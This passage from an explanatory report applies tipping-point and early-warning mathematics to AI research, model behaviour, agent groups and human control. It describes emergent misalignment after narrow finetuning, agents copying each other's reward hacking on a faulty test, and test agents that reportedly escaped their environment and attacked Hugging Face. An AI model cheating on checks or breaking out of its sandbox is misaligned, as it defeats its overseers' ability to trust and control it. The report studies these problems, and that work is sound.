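Epidemics are the most hopeful comparison because warning signs can be measured before an infection can cause an epidemic. Suppose travellers keep bringing a virus into a town. Each case infects R others on average, and R is below 1, so every outbreak dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases. If infections are random and independent, the variance of outbreak size is R/(1 − R)³. When R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, perhaps because immunity is fading, the average outbreak grows from 2 cases to 10, but the variance rises from 4 to 900. Health officials who record many small outbreaks could therefore see R approaching 1 before the first large epidemic.

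This works because the outbreaks are separate, numerous and short, and because officials can often trace who infected whom. AI research is more like one long outbreak with new cases every day. Thousands of improvements overlap, and nobody knows which ones led to which. Researchers could perhaps track individual ideas, such as a new way to speed up training, and record how much later work each one saved and what the saved effort produced. If the few most fruitful ideas began to account for a much larger share of progress, that would be a slow and approximate sign of a rising k. Companies would have to keep these records themselves.

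### Automated research and the five conditions

Speed is the main obstacle for the ordinary signals. Burtsev's equation, combined with a 4.5-month doubling time and the estimate of β that Chan and colleagues use, gives a rough recovery time for AI research. A departure from the trend would take about 1.3 years to shrink by two thirds at k = 0.6, and more than five years at k = 0.9. Clarke and colleagues found that the signals work only when a system responds about ten times as fast as its driver changes. By that standard, even at k = 0.6, automation would have to spread over 13 years or more for the signals to give a warning. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

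Measurements are also too infrequent, as they are for test scores, and the internal figures that might fill the gaps between model releases have been collected only recently. The noise also isn't steady. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which changes the pace of progress for reasons unrelated to feedback, and the AI models that rate automation at Anthropic will change too.

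Burtsev's model includes a trend that research returns to, but nobody has measured the pull toward it in real data. The case for a loss of stability is stronger than the case for any jump in test scores, because the feedback is known and part of it is already operating. But the existence of the threshold depends on whether r is above 1 when chips are scarce, which present data can't establish. A rising estimate of k would be better evidence on this than rising variance in AI progress, which would be weak evidence. The estimate could be useful well before k reached 1, since a k of 0.9 already multiplies every advance by ten if it lasts.

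## Sudden turns in the behaviour of models and groups of agents

The behaviour of AI systems can change abruptly even when their abilities stay the same. Researchers have reported such changes within a single conversation, during brief extra training, and across groups of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. There is good evidence of two stable states only for the opinions held by groups of agents.

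### When an answer turns from good to bad

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have derived a formula for how long a model's output stays good before it turns bad. The formula is based on attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate each word to the words before it.

A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that we can picture as an arrow. To find the dot product of two vectors, we multiply their matching numbers and add the results. The dot product is large when both arrows are long and point the same way. An attention head takes the dot product of the latest token with every token so far, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the vectors. In Johnson and Huo's simplified model, the next output is the candidate with the largest dot product with this average.

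Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, apply this to a neutral prompt A, good output B and bad output D, each of which can stand for a whole phrase. The number of good outputs before the first bad one is

n* = (A·B − A·D)·exp(A·B) / [(B·D − B·B)·exp(B·B)]

rounded up. The term A·B − A·D is the lead that the prompt gives to good output. The term B·D − B·B is how much each good output then favours bad output over more good output. The exponentials come from the attention weights.

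In their example, A is (0.383, −0.321), B is (0.820, 0) and D is (0.866, 0.500), omitting a third coordinate that is zero for all three. The prompt has a lead of 0.143 and an exponential of 1.37. Each good output counts against that lead by 0.0377 and has an exponential of 1.96. The formula gives 2.65, so the model produces three good outputs before turning bad.

Good output can lead to bad here because D is longer than B and points in a similar direction, so a context full of B has a larger dot product with D than with B itself. If B·B is larger than B·D, good output reinforces itself and never turns bad. If A·D is larger than A·B, the output is bad from the start.

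A delayed turn can therefore happen only if good output is not a stable state. The context drifts steadily toward B and crosses a fixed boundary on the way, so no stable state disappears and there is no reason to expect critical slowing down. Good and bad output could both be stable if each reinforced itself, but then the formula predicts no turn unless someone adds new content to the conversation.

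In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They asked each one three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The formula correctly predicted whether the turn would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases. Always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. A forecaster who averages 13 out of 18 would get 16 or more by luck about 9 percent of the time.

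The test also seems partly circular, because both the prediction and the observation of an immediate turn depend on the same comparison of dot products after the model has generated one token. As a separate check, another language model labelled whole sentences as good or bad, and its labels agreed with the vectors in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, because "The Earth is not flat" has a vector close to that of "The Earth is flat". However, the "bad" label also covered off-topic and garbled sentences, which models this small often produce.

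*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), a later paper, added a 12-billion-parameter model and reported 19 correct cases out of 21. It also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. A harmful reply was more likely when a larger share of the earlier messages in the conversation was harmful (odds ratio 4.7), while conversation length made almost no difference. This fits the idea that bad output reinforces itself, but a user's lasting preoccupation could produce a similar pattern. The analysis used message labels instead of internal vectors, so it doesn't test the formula directly, and it shows only persistence, which is weaker than hysteresis.

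The formula describes one attention head, but real models have many heads in many layers, with other processing in between. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, acknowledge the "massive over-simplifications" of the one-head version and derive a many-layer version, in which each layer mixes some of the prompt back into the context and so delays the turn. They also show that GPT-2 still falls into repetition when they strip it down to attention alone, which makes the mechanism plausible for small models. Outsiders can't read the internal vectors of closed models such as ChatGPT, so the only evidence for those models is a resemblance between the theory and published records of harmful replies.

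Johnson and Huo propose monitoring the lead of good over bad output during a conversation, which takes little computing. An operator would need examples of good and bad content chosen in advance, as well as access to the model's vectors. The tests don't measure how often an alarm based on this lead would go off in ordinary conversations.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Developers often finetune a finished model on a narrow task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it express a wish to harm people in answers about unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

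In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model with a copy finetuned on secure code, because any finetuning can weaken a model's good behaviour. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), did so in both runs.

On average, models had learned 93 percent of the coding task by the last version saved before the misbehaviour appeared. In one DeepSeek run, alignment stayed close to that of the comparison copy for the first 8 of about 40 steps and then fell sharply. Since the researchers saved the model only every few steps, they can't tell whether the drop was sudden or just steep. Progress on the task is a poor warning sign, because the last safe version came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 and most of the open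 models never became consistently misaligned. Developers still have a reason to stop training early, because in five of the seven affected runs, stopping in time avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the skill.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the claim of a sharp internal transition to Edward Turner and colleagues (2025). Turner and colleagues finetuned only a small add-on to the network, which in its simplest form writes along a single direction. They compared the direction from the add-on's current vector to its position five steps earlier with the direction to its position five steps later. The resulting measure is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses completely, so a spike indicates a sudden turn.

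Rao and colleagues tracked this quantity in a 14-billion-parameter model finetuned on risky financial advice. A spike appeared at about step 200, but it didn't match the rise in misaligned answers and didn't return in later rounds of training. The size of the training updates was no better an indicator.

The main experiment by Rao and colleagues is close to a test for hysteresis. They trained the model on bad advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples restored its behaviour, and it then resisted the second round of bad training, so the effect of the same training seemed to depend on the model's history. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of bad training worked again, which suggests that the apparent effect of the model's history came largely from the difference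 in length. A stricter test would slowly raise the share of bad examples and then lower it, to see whether the behaviour changes at different points on the way up and down.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for a second end state. They varied the learning schedule to see whether the same narrow training could produce a better-behaved model with a similar or lower training loss, and found no strong example. A second end state may still exist, but nobody has demonstrated one.

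*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt at an internal alarm. The researchers chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and found the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to each. Every 10 training steps, they measured how far the activity had moved along these directions. They then used a formula fitted to earlier runs to estimate the share of misaligned answers, and the alarm went off if the estimate exceeded 6 percent.

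On data sets not used to fit it, the alarm missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous versions and flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the misbehaviour or at the same time, so this count doesn't show how much warning a developer would get. Even without advance warning, the alarm is useful because it takes fewer resources than repeatedly testing the model's answers. It may need refitting when the model or the training method changes.

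Rao and colleagues also describe *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which identified a "toxic persona" feature in models' internal activity as the strongest predictor of emergent misalignment. Such a feature could be another internal warning sign, but a feature can predict misbehaviour without appearing before it. None of this work shows critical slowing down.

### One threshold in a crowd

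A change in one agent can also spread to others. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple model of how people join a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join first.

Suppose ten people will each join a riot once enough others have joined, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, and so on until all ten are rioting. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person still starts, but nobody follows because everyone else needs at least two others to have joined. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, so the two crowds would look almost the same in a survey of average attitudes.

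The second crowd also has two stable outcomes. If an outsider joins the lone rioter, two people are now active, enough to bring in everyone else one after another. When the outsider leaves, each of the ten still sees nine others taking part, so nobody stops. This kind of lasting change from a temporary push is called hysteresis.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) in effect measured such thresholds in AI agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the plan and predictions before each one. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. They could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by breaking an explicit rule to pass it.

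With the main model, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
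| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44 percent in the first row is far above 7 percent because these agents had read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, adding only that sentence raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

In Granovetter's terms, most gpt-4.1 agents have a threshold of one, meaning they cheat once another agent has, and about one in eleven has a threshold of zero, meaning it cheats without seeing another agent do so. If agents act independently, a team of 16 has a 78 percent chance of at least one cheat in its first round, and most of the others would then follow. Such a team is honest only until the first cheat, so there is no slow loss of stability to measure. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

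Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and no work carried an "accepted" label. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of cheats on one problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds.

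The planted cheater can't explain most of that first 11 percent, because only its six neighbours could see its work. Some agents probably cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail the faulty test. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest failures raised cheating from zero to 14 percent. Cheating also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the other problem given to the networks. Agents with cheating neighbours were therefore more likely to be working on a problem where cheating was common, which may exaggerate the contrast between 44 and 2 percent. The experiments that changed only the shared record are stronger evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's.

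Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw these cheats cheated too. This resembles hysteresis, but the cheat stayed in the record, where agents could still learn from it. A proper test would require removing the cheat and checking whether cheating returned to its old level.

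There is some evidence of memory within a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated 70 percent of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't seen one. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes (39 against 32 percent).

Warnings from an honest agent prevented much more cheating when they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the record had already marked it as accepted. The first accepted cheat is therefore a useful alarm, but the other agents may have seen it by the time a monitor does.

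### Opinions that stay after the pressure ends

The best evidence of two stable states in groups of agents comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They gave a group of agents, usually 50, a choice between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and chose again, with no memory of earlier steps. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics ranging from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

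Let m be the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely followed

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, h is their own bias toward the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The group settles where m = tanh(β(m + h)). If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, this equation has two stable solutions, and the group can hold an opinion that its members would not choose if they started evenly split. As the bias grows, the stable solution opposed to the bias disappears in a fold.

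De Marzo and colleagues tested this by adding agents that never changed their minds and later removing them. On one pair of opinions, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 to the opposite side, and it stayed there after they left. On another pair, where the formula gave only one stable state, even 225 of them had no lasting effect. When they slowly raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents, the group switched at a different point in each direction, close to the points the theory predicted from β and h. This hysteresis is much stronger evidence than any of the work on cheating or emergent misalignment.

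More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the two-state region for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 percent for a small version of GPT-5. "Misaligned" here means only that the group opposes its own usual preference, which isn't necessarily harmful. The agents chose without hearing any arguments, so the results may not carry over to teams that discuss real work.

### A majority that looks safe

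De Marzo and colleagues' equation implies that recovery should slow before a group switches, though they didn't test early warning signals. Near a stable state, the recovery rate is 1 − β(1 − m²) per round, where a round gives each agent one turn on average. The following numbers are for β = 2, with the agents' bias gradually turning against the opinion they hold.

| Bias against the current opinion | Share still holding it | Recovery rate |
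|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.29 |
| 0.266 | 85% | 0 |

A group with 90 percent agreement is close to switching, and its recovery rate has fallen by about two thirds. An operator could detect this by measuring how quickly the group returns to its earlier level of agreement after a few agents change sides, but not by measuring the level of agreement alone.

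Small groups might switch before the signal became clear. With 50 agents and a bias of 0.25, chance typically moves the share by about 8 percentage points, and a fall of 11 points would make the group switch. With 5,000 agents, the typical fluctuation is only 0.8 points. The method therefore suits large groups better, provided the agents influence one another as the equation assumes.

Groups of agents could meet most of the five conditions for a warning. An operator can log every choice, and the experiments on opinions show a stable state and a way to lose it. The noise would stay fairly steady if the group's size and instructions didn't change. The main difficulty is that the driver may change too quickly. At a bias of 0.25, a disturbance takes about 3.5 rounds to shrink by two thirds, so by Clarke and colleagues' standard the bias would have to change over at least 35 rounds. But a new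 version of the model or a large batch of stubborn agents can arrive in a single round.

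## Loss of human control over AI

An operator can count how many agents in a group of 50 hold each opinion, but nobody has a similar measure of how far a society still controls its AI systems. People still use the phrase "tipping point", as TIME did in September 2026 when it ran an article about growing alarm in the industry under the headline *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). A few researchers use it more literally and have tried to explain what tips and why.

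### The fold model applied to catastrophe

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies the mathematics of folds directly to AI. An AI system has a state, such as its degree of misalignment, and a parameter that drives it. Below a critical value of the parameter, the system stays near a safe state and causes no loss. Above that value, it jumps to a new state and causes a loss that increases with the size of the jump. Perrier argues that if the parameter fluctuates randomly, the chance of an enormous loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. Losses would then have a heavy tail, meaning that rare extreme events account for much of the total risk.

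The central claim is an equation:

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

The offset η(y) is how far α must exceed the threshold to cause a loss greater than y. The two probabilities converge only if η shrinks to zero as y grows. To ensure this, Perrier assumes that the jump becomes infinitely large as α approaches the threshold from above.

In the paper's own example, the stable state grows continuously from zero instead of jumping. The system moves downhill on a landscape V = x³ − αx, so dx/dt = α − 3x². This is the fold equation from the first section, with α as the margin and an extra factor of 3. The stable state is x = √(α/3), which is only 0.06 at α = 0.01, just past the threshold at zero, and 0.58 at α = 1. The example also runs in the wrong direction, because the argument requires a safe stable state when α is negative and the example has none there.

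With square-root growth, a larger loss needs a larger offset, so η can't shrink to zero as the equation requires. If the loss is x², then Y = α/3, and a loss of y needs α = 3y. Perrier's later formula also gives a larger offset for a larger loss. The claim still fails if the jump is infinite, because the largest losses would then occur in a narrow band just past the threshold, and the chance of landing in that band falls to zero as the band narrows. Taken literally, the equation with a shrinking η means that if the chance of crossing is 5 percent, there is a 5 percent chance of a loss above any amount, however large.

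The heavy tail therefore has to come from α. Suppose α follows a bell curve, the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, and losses grow in proportion to the distance past it. The chance of crossing the threshold is 2.3 percent, but the chance of going at least one standard deviation past it is 0.13 percent, and the chance of going at least two past it is 0.003 percent. Extreme losses are very unlikely unless extreme values of α are fairly common.

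A weaker result still holds. If losses occur only after the parameter crosses the threshold, the chance of a catastrophe can't exceed the chance of crossing. And in a fold with a second valley, the drop has a minimum size, so every crossing causes at least the corresponding loss. These two points support Perrier's advice to keep the parameter well away from the threshold, provided that a chance shock doesn't tip the system earlier. But following that advice requires knowing what the parameter is. Perrier suggests computing power, data, the system's autonomy or the strength of attacks on it, and says the choice is open to debate.

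### Many small harms and one trigger

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover by a system far more capable than people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. For years, AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and violations of rights have each done limited damage. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and people who have stopped trusting the news and their governments can't organise a response. Without the earlier damage, the same attack might have been a serious but temporary emergency.

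Kasirzadeh cites the 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues, and the comparison fits the ball-in-a-valley model well. The accumulated harms make the valley shallower, and the cyberattack is the shock that pushes the ball over the ridge. Investigators who looked only at the attack would therefore miss most of the cause.

But the scenario doesn't give anyone a threshold to watch. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to set critical values, and lists how to identify early warning signals among the open questions. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that such a process is too complex to track by arguing that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That is a good argument for trying, but it doesn't show that monitoring would succeed, since nobody has measured how strongly each kind of harm aggravates the others.

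### Losing influence without a collapse

Humans could also lose control gradually, without any dramatic event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People influence these systems visibly by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. Labour has received about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of that output. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

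Several feedback loops could cause humans to lose control over AI. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend some of that profit to influence politics and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. People also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because these loops also put pressure on the institutions they would use to resist.

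The decline could be hard to see in ordinary statistics, and its early stages could look normal, as with an ice sheet that has passed its threshold. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while labour's share of income fell from 60 to 12 percent, workers' total income would still double.

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human control effectively irreversible. Their best reason is that even the worst governments of the past depended on human labour, which limited how long they could neglect basic human needs, and AI could remove that limit. But the paper doesn't estimate the combined gain of the feedback loops, so it leaves open the possibility that the decline in human control might level off instead of sustaining itself. People could also become locked in gradually, as with smartphones, without crossing a threshold.

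*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies both kinds of scenario as gradual loss of control, in which no single system or event is to blame. Someone might anticipate and warn of the crash that ends Kasirzadeh's scenario, but the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never have a date to predict.

### A model of human dependence

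The most explicit threshold comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They model human capability H and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the AI's capability, with 1 as the level of a human expert:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn by doing tasks themselves, learn faster if they already have some skill, and forget what they delegate. The speed of learning, α, is unrelated to Perrier's α. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too.

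The model has two stable states as long as K is below 1. In one, people have full capability and delegate nothing, and in the other they delegate everything and have no capability. Near the first state, a small rise in delegation fades at the rate γ(1 − K). This rate falls from 0.5γ at K = 0.5 to 0.15γ at K = 0.85 and reaches zero at K = 1, so the model predicts critical slowing down.

When Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with random variation, capability collapsed well before K reached 1.

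| AI capability K | Average human capability H |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Chance fluctuations pushed people into dependence while the skilled state was still stable. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. The threshold stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other settings.

The paper also says that a dependent society might need centuries to recover, because relearning takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α. This is longer than the equations imply, because once people have relearned a little, that skill speeds up the rest. If everyone stopped delegating, the first equation would restore half of full capability in about 4.6/α. The paper's own sensitivity test supports the shorter estimate, since raising ε 25-fold shortened recovery only 2.8-fold. The hysteresis in the model comes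 more from delegation than from learning. The dependent state remains stable however far K falls, so making the AI less capable wouldn't be enough, and people would have to deliberately stop using it.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports the rates of decay but not the existence of a threshold. They fitted β to four studies, including one in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths fell by 21 percent when they lost AI assistance after 12 weeks of using it. Each fit adjusted one number to match one observation, so a match was guaranteed. They then fitted the capability equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The equation matched well, but they used internet access as a proxy for delegation, and scores also fell for other reasons.

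Measured by scores on professional tests, K rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023, and later AI models scored higher. If those scores reflect real capability, which Park and colleagues doubt, the people who rely most on AI have been past the threshold for more than three years. In that case, the model makes the testable prediction that their unaided performance is already collapsing and would stay low even if the AI got worse. In the simulations, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raised average capability from 0.16 to 0.31 at K = 0.9.

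Even a correct model of overseers' skill would explain only part of their control over AI. Overseers who can't do a task themselves will struggle to judge whether an AI has done it properly. But control also depends on how fast the system acts, since even skilled overseers can lose control of one that acts too fast, and on whether overseers can switch it off, which they may still be able to do without being skilled at the task.

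### What to measure, and who pushes back

These accounts each describe a different quantity: a system's misalignment, a society's resilience, people's share of economic power, and their skill without AI's help. These quantities don't have to change together; a country could hand much of its economy to AI while strengthening its legal power to shut systems down. Until researchers agree on a state variable for human control, they can't treat a threshold in one of these quantities as a threshold in control.

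Societies also respond to new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, for example, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike partly over the use of AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out most of the feedback that dampens change, such as strikes, protest movements and regulation. Jedlička also objects that they assume AI spreads fairly uniformly, despite large differences between the United States, the European Union and China.

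This is a strong objection to any scenario in which people stay passive, but Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The outcome depends on whether people respond strongly and quickly enough to keep the loop gain below 1, which neither side has estimated.

Jedlička argues that a forecast about AI, unlike one about an ocean current, can affect the outcome it predicts because people act on it, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. A credible warning about AI could bring on a ban, a panic or a race to get ahead. Jedlička calls an upheaval of this kind a social singularity, and it could occur before AI reached any technical threshold. A forecast of lost control could therefore turn out wrong because it led people to prevent that loss.

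### Warning levels in practice

People who have to prepare for a loss of control mostly use lists of observed events. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to look for, such as deception and resistance to shutdown, and proposes five warning levels above a baseline.

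| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, several signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
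| 5, emergency | Controls compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

Above a certain point on the scale, nobody can return the systems to a safe state without destructive measures. This resembles a point of no return, but the levels describe what has already happened rather than how much margin is left. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but they warn that the systems may already be in wide use by level 4 and that AI can act faster than people can respond. They take no position on the current level.

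Someone must also be ready to act on a warning. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend a shared definition, detection criteria, rehearsed escalation procedures, and containment measures prepared in advance.

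### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the incident the first real-world case of loss of control, though its immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI's staff were unaware of it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

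The incident is hard to place on the five-level scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it hit a real company, which suggests an isolated incident at level 2, and it did measurable harm, a criterion for level 4. Not everyone would count it as a loss of control. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) rejects the idea that the lesson is about AI going rogue and argues that self-serving hype is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes.

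The breach was abrupt, but it wasn't a tipping event in the sense used for ice sheets or ocean currents, because people regained control and there is no sign that it sustained itself. In the valley picture, it was a large push followed by a return. The time taken to return is more informative, since several days is a long time for systems that act in seconds.

The response also supports Jedlička's point about damping feedback. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was slowing development, that its measures included a two-week pause in model testing, and that it was keeping some of its largest planned training runs on hold. But the damping came late. A New York Times report, quoted by Marcus in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), says that two employees had told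 executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring models properly during tests, and that no new security measures followed. The employees knew about a particular weakness and didn't need a statistical trend to see it.

Separately, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September, during a wider review of how its agents had used the internet in training and evaluation.

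### Counting incidents or timing recovery

After July, other companies reported incidents of their own. A simple count would therefore show a sudden surge, much of it due to increased disclosure. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes a case from May that Google confirmed only after a newspaper asked about it, and one from 18 June that Australia's prime minister made public after OpenAI was slow to reveal it. Companies are also looking harder for incidents. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, so it should find more incidents even if its models behave no worse. Pauses in training or testing lower the count because they leave fewer chances for an incident.

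A change in the rate of serious incidents is also hard to detect when there are few of them. Suppose they happen at random, four times a year on average, and an alarm goes off in any year with eight or more. Chance alone would trigger it in about 5 percent of years. If the true rate doubled, it would still fail to go off in 45 percent of years. Real incidents are probably more erratic than this, because misbehaviour can spread between agents, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

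The drone study's suggested measure, corrective effort, would be more informative. A company could record how long each unauthorised action lasts before someone notices it, how long the fix takes to work, and how often the same fault returns. Including small faults would provide far more data. If those times lengthened while the types of task and the monitoring stayed the same, control would be weakening even in a year without a serious incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a change that could affect these times, in which an alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Nobody has yet shown that recovery times lengthen before a loss of control.

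### Control and the five conditions

For society as a whole, the first condition fails because there is no agreed state variable. Available substitutes, such as labour's share of income, are measured too rarely to give early warning. A single company could measure correction times daily, but if an AI system can change what its monitors see, those measurements may no longer reflect the underlying state.

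A stable state of human control over AI is plausible, because laws, markets and public protest counteract losses of control. But nobody has measured how quickly these forces restore control after a disturbance, and the level of control that people regard as normal is shifting as they hand over more work to AI.

AI capability is almost certainly changing too fast for the usual warning signals to work. If institutions take two years to correct a problem, then by Clarke and colleagues' standard the change would have to take about 20 years. On Park and colleagues' measure, one new generation of models covered most of the distance from 0.57 to 1. The signals also require steady noise and measurement, and that condition fails because reporting, monitoring and the amount of testing all changed within a few months of July 2026.

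On the fifth condition, both the reinforcing loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe and the loop between skill and delegation could make human control unstable. The strength of these loops and of the response is unknown. A rise in correction times would be worth acting on whether or not a threshold exists. Steady correction times would be weaker evidence of safety, because a decisive takeover might happen without any gradual loss of control.

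## Acting on a threshold whose position is unknown

Governments and companies have to decide how much risk to take without knowing where the threshold is, or whether there is one. Economists have studied this problem with laboratory games in which a group must pay to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation usually collapses when groups don't know where the threshold is, but they cooperate well when they do, even if they don't know how bad the catastrophe would be.

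### Paying to avoid a catastrophe

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, although the researchers didn't mention climate to the players. They could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips in total, every player lost about €15. Each player also had €20 in reserve, so nobody could finish in debt.

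Before buying chips, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. Ten groups played under each of four conditions. Where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised wheel drew its value after the players had bought their chips, with every value in the range equally likely.

| Chips needed | Loss per player | Average number bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
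|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
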